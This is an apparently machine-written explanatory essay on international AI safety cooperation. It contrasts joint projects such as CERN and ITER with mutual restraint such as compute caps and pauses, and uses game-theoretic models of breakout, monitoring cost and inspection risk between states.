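# Joint construction versus mutual restraint in international AI safety cooperation

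## Two ways for states to cooperate on AI safety

International cooperation on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) takes two main forms. States can build, fund or run something together, such as a programme for testing AI models or a shared research laboratory. Or each state can agree not to do something it would otherwise be free to do, such as training AI models above a certain size. Interest in both grew after 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that international cooperation was the best way to deal with many of the risks of AI.

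Britain and the United States have tried joint construction through their AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models and study their risks. The two institutes have run a joint exercise in safety research and testing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the exercise as an example of governments pursuing a shared goal through a joint activity. An exercise like this gives both governments new test results and some experience of working together.

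*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty written by researchers rather than governments, would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If two governments each promised to stay within that limit and did so, their cooperation would prevent larger training runs but produce nothing they could show.

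States can cooperate on AI safety through joint construction, in which they build, fund or run something together, or through mutual restraint, in which each agrees not to do something it could otherwise do. Each state in a joint project contributes something, such as money, scientists, equipment or access to its own models and data. Restraint requires little government spending, but it can still be the greater sacrifice, because the state gives up whatever economic or military advantage the forbidden activity would have brought.

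Mutual restraint in AI also has to bind private companies, because they train most of the largest models. A government that accepts a limit is therefore promising to impose it on firms that may not want it. A joint testing programme can operate with whatever access the companies grant.

Some cooperation fits neither description. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues count this as cooperation, although the Americans acted unilaterally and the two sides built nothing together. A treaty can also combine the two forms, for example by banning an activity and setting up a common inspectorate to look for it.

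### Where the distinction comes from

Mutual restraint is a term from the study of global public goods. One person's use of a public good leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can exclude anyone from it. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing. One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing away from a neighbour's, and both see more if the lights around them are dimmer. But people have little reason to contribute to a public good if they will benefit either way. Economists use the term free riding for enjoying the benefit of a joint effort without contributing a fair share.

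Within a country, the government can deal with free riders by taxing them, but there is no world government to tax states. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett concluded that any arrangement for supplying a public good across borders has to be self-enforcing, meaning states must find it worthwhile to keep to it.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by what it takes to supply them. A single best effort is a good that one country, or one group acting together, can supply for everybody. His standard example is deflecting an asteroid on course for the Earth. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, written for *Resources*, he argued that a single country would have reason enough to do this alone. A weakest-link good depends on whichever country does least. The last endemic case of smallpox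 occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would have survived if health workers there had failed to contain it. An aggregate effort, such as slowing climate change, depends on the sum of what all countries do.

In Barrett's scheme, mutual restraint covers goods that exist because countries refrain from doing something. He lists the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, and bans on nuclear testing and on biotechnology research. Coordination covers goods that exist because countries do the same thing, such as measuring time the same way or building oil tankers to a common standard. A separate chapter on financing covers how countries split the cost of a good they pay for together.

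AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced a table in which Barrett compares the five types. Two of its rows concern money and enforcement:

| Type of good | Do countries need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Yes, if they supply it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Sometimes | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
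| Aggregate effort | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | No | Yes |
| Coordination | No | No, once enough countries take part |

Mutual restraint is the only type with no bill to divide and a serious enforcement problem.

Barrett's nearest equivalent to joint construction is a single best effort that several countries supply together. His chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods includes a test of when they will need to do this. Let C be the cost of the good and B₁ the benefit to the country that gains most from it. If B₁ is larger than C, that country will probably pay for the whole thing, and the others will benefit for free. Barrett's example is the American development of polio vaccines. If B₁ is smaller than C, but the combined benefits to all the countries (B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N) are larger than C, the countries need to share the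 cost. With a cost of 10 and benefits of 6, 4 and 3, for instance, no country will act alone, but all three can come out ahead if they split the cost sensibly. Barrett's examples of this case are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion reactor.

The same test applies to AI safety. If a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model is worth more to the United States than it costs to develop, the United States has reason to develop it even without partners. An agreement would then divide the cost more fairly, and perhaps improve the work, but the method would probably exist anyway.

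The same 2016 AI Impacts essay applied Barrett's scheme to AI, assuming that governments rather than companies would lead the development of AI far more capable than humans. It classed making such a system safe as a single best effort problem, and the danger that a government would capture the benefits for its own country or political allies as a mutual restraint problem. The essay also warned that governments in a race might put speed ahead of safety. Joint research could then succeed and still do little good, because nobody would take the time to use the results.

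Barrett's types overlap more than the table suggests. The table lists protecting the ozone layer as an aggregate effort, but the earlier chapter uses it as an example of mutual restraint, since each country's task was to stop emitting the chemicals that destroy ozone. Both descriptions are right, because "aggregate effort" describes how the contributions combine and "restraint" describes what each country does. A limit on the size of AI models is also a restraint, but how the contributions combine depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. If a single oversized model could cause a catastrophe, the limit is like a weakest-link good, and the least compliant state determines the outcome for everyone. A small violation might then do great damage, whereas a small violation of the ozone limits does little.

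Mutual restraint also raises the question of whether abstaining is a good at all. In a review that shares the title of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) praised the framework but thought Barrett had stretched it too far by treating international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods. For Anomaly, the idea of public goods is appealing because everyone can recognise certain outcomes as beneficial whatever their moral commitments, and he doubted that these bans qualified. The objection also applies to AI. Hardly anyone wants the asteroid to hit, but people disagree much more about whether the world would be better off without AI models above a certain size. Supporters of a limit therefore have to win that argument before they face the problem of cheating.

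### "Collaboration" and "coordination"

Scholars often describe these arrangements with the words collaboration and coordination, but they use them in conflicting senses. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) explains why self-interested states set up international rules. In Stein's usage, states coordinate when they share an interest in avoiding some outcome, such as a collision, and need a common rule to avoid it. A driver who ignores a traffic light, for example, is likely to suffer at once, so the rule is largely self-enforcing. States collaborate when each could do better by breaking the rule while the others keep it, so collaboration requires some way to monitor cheating and secure compliance.

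Bucknall and colleagues draw the distinction differently. They define collaboration as pursuing a shared goal jointly, as in the British-American testing exercise. Coordination means acknowledging a common view, or pursuing common goals independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed shared intentions on AI without undertaking any joint work. They note in a footnote that there is little academic consensus on what the words mean.

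A limit on the size of AI models is collaboration in Stein's terms, because each state could gain by cheating, but it looks like coordination in the terms of Bucknall and colleagues, because each state complies separately on its own territory. "Joint construction" and "mutual restraint" are safer terms because they describe only what the states do, not whether any state has a reason to cheat.

### Compute, caps and pauses

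Most proposals for restraint in AI concern compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. According to the same draft treaty, sixteen H100s (specialised AI chips) take about a week to perform 10²² operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, which would have taken the same sixteen chips almost six years.

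A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the compute that a party may hold or use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that negotiators can set the cap as a total (FLOP), which limits the computation that goes into one model, or as a processing speed (FLOP per second), which limits how powerful a cluster of chips can be. The caps in four proposals that the paper compares range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest would rule out a model like DeepSeek-V3, and the highest would permit a training run more than three hundred times as large. The paper also points out that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would make a fixed cap less effective.

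A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. That level rises, so a frontier model can soon become ordinary, while a compute cap set in FLOP stays fixed. A pause is an agreed halt in the development of more capable AI models, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. States could use a compute cap to carry out a pause, but a cap is not itself a pause, because developers can also make models more capable by finding better methods. AI safety institutes would often do much of the technical work. The general term is useful because governments rename these bodies, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute.

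Most proposals depend on the United States and China, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as the two leading AI powers. A cap that left out either would restrict everyone except one of the strongest competitors. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' largest collaborator.

The American and Chinese governments have done much less. Their presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. In November 2024 they agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a restraint without a joint project. American export controls also restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, explicitly to protect an American lead in AI, so any negotiation over a mutual limit would start with the United States already trying to limit China.

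A cap would be hard to enforce without the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands, because TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

Which AI safety goals can states reach by building something together, and which require them to hold back? A second question is how far the common claim holds that only restraint needs verification, the means by which one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. The claim rests on the idea that partners in a joint project can see for themselves what they have built. Barrett's table gives it some support, since enforcement is not normally a problem for a single best effort. But partners still have to watch for a member that pays less than its share or, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, uses what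 it learns from joint safety research to strengthen its own AI.

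## Why a promise to abstain has to be checked

Suppose two states are deciding whether to contribute to a joint project, such as a shared method for testing AI models. Each contribution costs the contributor 2 units and gives both states a benefit of 1.5, because both can use the result. If both contribute, each gets 3 at a cost of 2, a net gain of 1. If only one contributes, it loses 0.5 and the other gains 1.5. If neither contributes, both get 0. In the table, state A's payoff comes first.

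| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| A does not | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A ends up 0.5 better off by keeping its money, and the same goes for B. Both therefore keep their money and get 0, when each could have had 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A pause in AI development can have the same structure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries, a leader and a follower, to stop making their AI models more capable while continuing safety research. In this table, the leader's payoff comes first.

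| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan derives the payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two expect to share equally unless one breaks away. A catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, would reduce both values to zero. Its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

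Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A breakout is a secret or sudden breach that gives the violator a lead before the others can respond. A breakout that the rival never answers is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the violator. The country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

In both games, a state does best by cheating while the other keeps its word, and worst by keeping its word while the other cheats. The order of the payoffs therefore cannot explain why one kind of agreement needs more checking. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022) similarly argue that providing and maintaining public goods are both social dilemmas for selfish players.

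### Contributing and refraining in the laboratory

People are not entirely selfish, and in experiments they treat the two situations differently even when the payoffs are identical. Andreoni (1995), in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, put 80 economics students into groups of five and gave each student 60 tokens a round. A token in a private account earned the student one cent. A token in a public account earned half a cent for every member of the group, including the contributor. A group earned most if all its tokens went into the public account, but each student earned most by putting in nothing.

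Half the students read instructions that described the choice as a way to benefit the others. The other half read that every token they put in a private account would cost each of the other group members half a cent. These students also received 120 cents automatically each round, so that every combination of choices paid the same under both descriptions. The students played ten rounds and changed groups each time, so nobody could build a reputation.

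The students who read about benefits put an average of 34% of their tokens into the public account, and those who read about harm put in 16%. In the last round the averages were 21% and 1%, and nine out of ten students in the harm group contributed nothing. Only one of the 80 students failed a test on which choices would earn the most, so confusion is unlikely to explain the gap. Andreoni concluded that people must enjoy doing a good deed more than they enjoy not doing a bad one.

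Later experiments support the finding. *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2017) found that low cooperation was more common when people had to maintain a public good than when they had to create one. People maintaining a good were less inclined to return cooperation but more inclined to punish. *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, which studied the same framing effect, found that it was strongest among individualistic participants and small among those who were already cooperative.

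These results are weak evidence about governments. The players were students choosing alone, for cents, while governments decide through ministries and legislatures with far more at stake. At most, the experiments suggest that voters and officials may support a joint laboratory more readily than a compute cap that would benefit them equally.

The experiments also leave out the main difficulty with restraint between states. The students in Andreoni's study learned after every round how much their group had put into the public account, and nobody could gain a permanent lead from one selfish round.

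### Answering a breach

No world government can enforce an agreement between states, so each state has to rely on what it can do itself when the other cheats. In a joint project, it can stop paying. Suppose the two states in the first table pay in yearly instalments, and each stops for good if the other misses a payment. A state that skips a payment gets 1.5 that year instead of 1, and nothing afterwards. If p is the probability that the project continues for another year, a state that keeps paying can expect 1/(1 − p) in total, which is at least 1.5 whenever p is one third or more. Both states therefore have a reason to pay even when the project's future is uncertain. The threat to stop is believable because a state that kept paying alone would lose 0.5 a year.

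This works because the partners notice a missed payment quickly and the damage is small. It works less well at the end of a project, when there are no later years of cooperation to lose, and when states contribute in kind. A government can send its second-best scientists to a joint laboratory, or keep its most revealing test results to itself, and its partners may take years to realise. Joint projects therefore need some checking too, especially when contributions are hard to measure.

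A state can also respond to a breach of restraint by restarting its own programme. This threat would work very well if the state noticed every breach at once. A country that broke Gan's pause would then immediately face a rival that was also advancing, and would get a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5.

A state can break a promise to abstain without leaving its own territory. Partners in a joint project can notice a missed payment because the shared budget falls short, but a secret training run causes no such shortfall. By the time the other side finds out, the violator may have a lead that the other side can't close by restarting its own development. The response window is the time a state has to detect a breach and respond before the violator's lead becomes decisive. A longer window gives the other side more chances to discover a breach in time.

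### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan estimates the response window from a model of how quickly a follower can catch up. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months rather than six. A follower that breaks out on the first day of a pause therefore gives the leader 12 months to respond, and Gan assumes the follower would have the same time if the leader broke out.

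The two countries first agree how much monitoring to pay for. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings it would produce each month if one country were cheating, and each country pays 27 times that number. Each country then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If the monitors discover a breach within the window, the other country restarts and both end up in the race, worth 1.0 to each. Otherwise, the violator gets the full 3.2.

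A country that keeps the agreement gets a payoff of 2.5. A successful breakout would raise this to 3.2, and an unsuccessful one would lower it to 1.0. If q is the probability that monitors detect a breakout in time, its average payoff is 3.2 − 2.2q, which equals 2.5 when q is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. A detection rate of roughly one in three is therefore enough to make cheating worse on average than complying.

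If findings arrive at random at a rate of m a month, the chance of no finding in 12 months is e^(−12m). Cheating stops being attractive when that chance is 1.5/2.2 or lower, so 12m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation because it grows as a breakout becomes more attractive relative to cooperating. Dividing it by 12 gives the minimum monitoring rate, about 0.032 findings a month. The average wait for a finding is then about 31 months, far longer than the 12-month window.

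Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating instead of racing, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At a price of 27, it can buy at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement requires only 0.032, so it is possible. Each country would spend about 0.86 on monitoring and keep 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

Monitoring that is enough to deter a breakout may not be enough to stop one. If a country broke out anyway, perhaps because it valued strategic control more than Gan assumes or misjudged the odds, the monitors would miss it 68% of the time. Many governments would find that unacceptable. By Gan's formula, holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would require about 0.19 findings a month and cost each country more than 5, over three times what it gains from cooperating. Even at 0.056 findings a month, the most that either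 would pay for, the monitors would miss about half of all breakouts. The agreement in this example holds only if both governments calculate as the model assumes.

### Why the agreement runs out

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips, and in Gan's example their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. While both comply, neither uses that capacity to advance, and the gap between them stays the same. But a follower that breaks out after two years can do its own research four times as fast as one that breaks out on the first day, so it needs much less time to catch up.

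| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

As the window gets shorter, the monitors have to produce findings faster. At month 18.9 the window has shrunk to 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, and the required rate reaches 0.056, the most the countries will pay for. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost each country more than it gains by avoiding a race, so neither would renew the agreement.

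How long the agreement remains worthwhile depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, it is worthwhile until month 31.8, and at double the price it is never worthwhile. The date moves to month 14.8 if a country needs a month to restart its programme after a finding, and to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If compute did not grow, the window would stay the same length. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would therefore last longer, although inspectors would have to look for hidden chips too.

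Verified safety research on both sides can also extend the agreement. In Gan's model, the follower normally builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. The two countries could agree that the follower will match the leader's safety research for as long as both comply, and have inspectors check this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6% with matched research and 2.3% without it, a cut of about a third. The same proportional cut would reduce the 10% risk in the payoff table to 6.8%.

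The payoff from cooperating then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, while the payoff from a breakout stays at 3.2. Cheating becomes a little less tempting, and each country is willing to pay a little more for monitoring. A window of 5.4 months is therefore long enough, and the window shrinks to that length only in month 25.5. The follower could still catch up just as quickly, so the extra six and a half months come entirely from making the agreement worth more. Checking the safety research also costs money, but the agreement still lasts longer if monitoring costs no more than 27% above Gan's baseline.

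In this part of the model, shared work makes a restraint last longer, which matters for the choice between the two kinds of cooperation. The countries can work in separate laboratories, as long as they do the research and can prove it.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring price for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts. The general result, which is more robust, is that a secret programme needs less and less time to catch up if compute keeps growing while capabilities stand still.

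The model also simplifies by assuming that monitors never raise false alarms, that every finding is public and true, and that a country that breaks out cannot change its mind. It treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but Gan notes that the example does not quite support this. Even if the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still wins the race to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

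Agreement is also easier between a leader and a follower than between two near equals. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's baseline price for monitoring, no agreement is worthwhile from the start. Gan wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, a proposal for a five-year pause by the United States and China. These results suggest such a pause would need much cheaper monitoring than the example assumes.

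The danger of a race can also make a pause harder to enforce. Gan ran another version of the game with risks taken from the underlying simulation, where a full race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At the start of a pause in this version, the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than rejoin the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* describes the same difficulty with treaties in general. Punishing a violator usually hurts the countries that do it, so the harshest threats are often the least credible.

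### When pausing is already in a state's interest

In Gan's model, countries always want to cheat if they can get away with it, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that countries would not necessarily want to. Their model has two states that each choose whether to race towards artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work, or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth less. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would mean a loss of C for both states. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to build superintelligence first.

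The outcome depends mainly on C, the cost of losing control compared with the benefit of winning. Take two equally capable states, a contest in which the winner takes everything, and little uncertainty about the technology. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
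- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it.

In the middle range, which Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world, neither state wants to cheat on a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. An agreement could work if each state could convince the other that it will stop.

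Gan's payoff formula shows how close the two models are. Gan assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe when one country advances alone. If the risk were 34%, an unanswered breakout would be worth 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as cooperating. Above 34%, a country would not want to break out even if it were certain to go unnoticed. Much of the difference between the two models is therefore in how dangerous they assume a secret programme would be to the state that runs it.

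Verification would still be useful in the Trust world, because it could give each state the assurance it needs. Each state would also have to know what its rival believes. A government that thinks losing control is unlikely may still want to cheat, and its rival cannot easily tell whether it is facing such a government. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. In their model, the states choose only once, so there is no secret breach to detect, and the result cannot show that a pause would hold without inspections.

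Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes American opinion polls, a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since. This is evidence that concern has spread, but it gives little indication of how much power any government would give up to reduce the risk. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

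### Inspection as a danger

Gan treats monitoring as a cost that the two countries have to pay. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this cost is usually tiny compared with that of an arms race. They think states refuse inspections because inspectors learn too much. For example, someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also finds out how to attack it.

Monitoring must therefore reveal enough that a state would expect its rival to notice if it cheated, but not so much that the rival would rather use the information to attack, or to arm more effectively, than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would gain from one.

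If monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, this trade-off would disappear, and Coe and Vaynman's model implies that two states could then always reach an agreement, however tempting a breach might be. With perfect monitoring, each would immediately see its rival start to arm and could respond as quickly as it would have without the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the danger is Iraq in the 1990s. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. But the security office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have exposed his defences. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters against him. Iraq obstructed the inspections, and Washington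 took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened if Iraq could have proved its compliance without exposing Saddam's defences. That is hard to establish, since it assumes that American leaders would have accepted a clean result.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s succeeded partly because they needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on aircraft would have required visits to factories, because a plant that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections because it feared they would reveal how low its weapons stocks had fallen. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France found out, it might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

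States can sometimes reduce the danger that inspections will expose secrets. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. A later proposal gave inspectors access to a single production site, where a sensor would identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest handing the task to a neutral inspector, but both sides would have to trust that nobody had infiltrated it.

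AI is likely to be a hard case. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 military technologies and found that two features make limits difficult. A technology may look the same in military and civilian use, so inspectors have to examine it closely to spot a violation. It may also be so widespread in industry and the armed forces that close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets. Where both were true, as with drones and cyber weapons, states almost never agreed on limits.

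Advanced AI seems to have both features. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and a data centre may hold trade secrets and military work alongside what inspectors need to see. The proposed chip counts and data centre audits would make AI easier to check, but inspectors would still be working inside buildings that may hold those secrets.

Joint projects carry security risks too, since a partner may learn something useful, but each state can choose which people, machines and data to bring. In 1932, for example, Britain could have shared a laboratory with France without revealing how few weapons it had. Inspectors checking that a state is abstaining, however, need access to places it has not offered, because a state is unlikely to put a secret programme in a building it has declared.

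## CERN and ITER: laboratories that states built together

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, are two of the largest joint projects in science. ITER is meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, could be a practical source of energy. Both projects rest on treaties that commit governments to contribute for years, but the treaties treat late payers and unwanted partners very differently.

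### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN. Under its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory does no military work and must publish its results or otherwise make them available. Members help scientists and information move between countries, but they can withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

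The UK Foreign Office's 1960 printing of the original CERN convention lists the first budget shares, including 23.84% each for France and Britain, 17.70% for West Germany, 10.20% for Italy and 0.97% for Greece. Since 1957 the CERN Council, where each member has one vote, has reset the shares every three years according to national income. Governments already publish their income figures, and using them spares members from arguing over who benefits most from particle physics.

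The founders also protected themselves against states that might wait for others to pay. The convention could come into force only when seven states, including Switzerland, had ratified it and their shares of the contributions added up to at least 75%. Without France and Britain, the other ten states had only 52%, so a government that ratified early could not end up paying for a laboratory that both of the largest contributors had declined to fund. A state that joins later makes a special payment towards what the earlier members have already spent, and CERN uses it to reduce those members' contributions.

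Outsiders can read what CERN publishes for free. Members pay for a vote on what CERN builds and for the right to take part in the work. States have a reason to join because access to the machines, unlike the published knowledge, is not a public good.

### How ITER works

ITER began as a project between Cold War rivals, with Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev pushing it forward (Science Business, 2022). Seven members later signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006): China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. As the host, Europe pays almost half of the construction cost, and the other six split the rest equally, at about 9% each (ITER, 2026).

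ITER members provide much of their contribution in kind, as goods or services instead of money. Each has a domestic agency that orders components to agreed specifications and delivers them to the site. In October 2026, Europe finished the last of its sectors for the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will contain the fusion reactions, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Russia shipped a magnet nine metres wide to France in November 2022.

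In-kind contributions are politically attractive because governments can spend the money at home. The European Commission counts more than €6 billion of investment in European industry through ITER. In-kind contributions also make each member bear the risk of rising costs for the components it owes, because it has to deliver them whatever they end up costing.

ITER's members share the scientific and technological benefits equally, even though Europe pays about five times as much as any other member. The Council's most important decisions require unanimity, but when it votes on other matters, members that contribute more have more voting weight.

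### How the partners check contributions

Contributions to CERN are easy to check because the laboratory tells each member how much it owes and when, and a missing payment shows up in the accounts. Every member has a seat on the committee that examines the budget, and auditors check that the laboratory has spent the money as planned.

ITER also has to check whether the parts work. Its Director-General is responsible for their quality, monitors whether the work is on time, and accepts each task when it is complete. Members host ITER field teams where the project needs them. A board with one auditor from each member examines the accounts. Every two years, an independent assessor with full access to ITER's staff and records reviews its management.

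These people check ITER's own affairs and the goods it has ordered. They have no authority to search a member's territory for other fusion research, and no reason to, because such research would break no rule. The ITER agreement leaves members free to use technology they develop independently for their own purposes. China could run a separate fusion programme in secret, even a military one, without breaking the agreement. But under a compute cap, a secret data centre could itself be a violation.

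The ITER agreement does contain one element of restraint, a promise by members to use whatever they receive through the project only for peaceful purposes and not to pass it on for use in weapons. The agreement provides no inspectors to enforce this. Members can accept their absence because such a reactor offers little direct help to a weapons programme, and because none of them has to transfer anything that its own export controls forbid.

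Acceptance tests can also miss faults. In June 2024 ITER was repairing vacuum vessel sectors and the thermal shield, according to IPPLM, a Polish plasma physics institute. Some of the faulty parts had already reached the site. But ITER did not have to prove bad faith, since a faulty part needs repairing whatever the cause. Inspectors who found an undeclared data centre would have the harder task of judging whether the breach was deliberate, because the other side's response would depend on it.

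### ITER's delays and rising costs

Planners first expected ITER to cost €5.9 billion and to begin operating in 2016. By 2016 the estimated cost had reached about €20 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). In 2018 the project was still scheduled to reach first plasma, the first test with electrically charged gas, by the end of 2025 (Research Professional News, 2018). The current plan, Baseline 2024, puts the first fusion operation in 2035, 19 years after the original starting date, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

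Europe's costs have grown too. Its agency, Fusion for Energy, once estimated its share of construction at €12 billion in 2008 prices, €5.4 billion more than EU governments had approved in 2010, according to Agence Europe. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors drew attention to a new estimate of €25.8 billion, in 2024 prices, for everything Europe has to deliver. Some of the difference between the two figures is inflation. Supply problems caused by the pandemic and the war in Ukraine explain little of the growth, since Fusion for Energy puts their total effect at €246 million in 2008 prices.

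The work has gone better recently. ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of schedule and spending less than planned. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and they expect to install the last in about a year. But the schedule was only two years old and already allowed for the earlier delays.

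The delays have also created a legal problem. The ITER agreement lasts 35 years from October 2007, and the last five are set aside for shutting down the reactor. On the current schedule, that would leave only about two years for fusion experiments. The Council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but it has to decide unanimously by 2036, so every member, including Russia, will have a veto.

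Some members have also failed to pay on time. Two months after the ITER agreement came into force, the US Congress removed nearly all of the American contribution from the 2008 budget. The project continued without the money, and the United States later resumed its payments. The other partners could see the shortfall at once, but they could do little about it because the agreement itself sets no penalty for late payment.

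### Russia after 2022

The two treaties differ most in how they deal with a member that stops paying, wants to leave, or is no longer welcome.

| Situation | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| A member falls behind on payments | It loses its vote once it owes more than the dues for the current and previous years, unless the Council makes an exception | No set penalty in the agreement |
| A member wants to leave | Possible since the convention's seventh year | Possible since the agreement's tenth year, but the member still owes its share of construction, and Europe cannot leave |
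| The others want a member out | Two-thirds of members can expel one that fails to meet its obligations | No procedure for expulsion |

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested both organisations. Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and worked with the laboratory under a cooperation agreement that CERN allowed to expire in November 2024. CERN lost Russian scientists and some equipment, but it could carry on because its budget came from its members.

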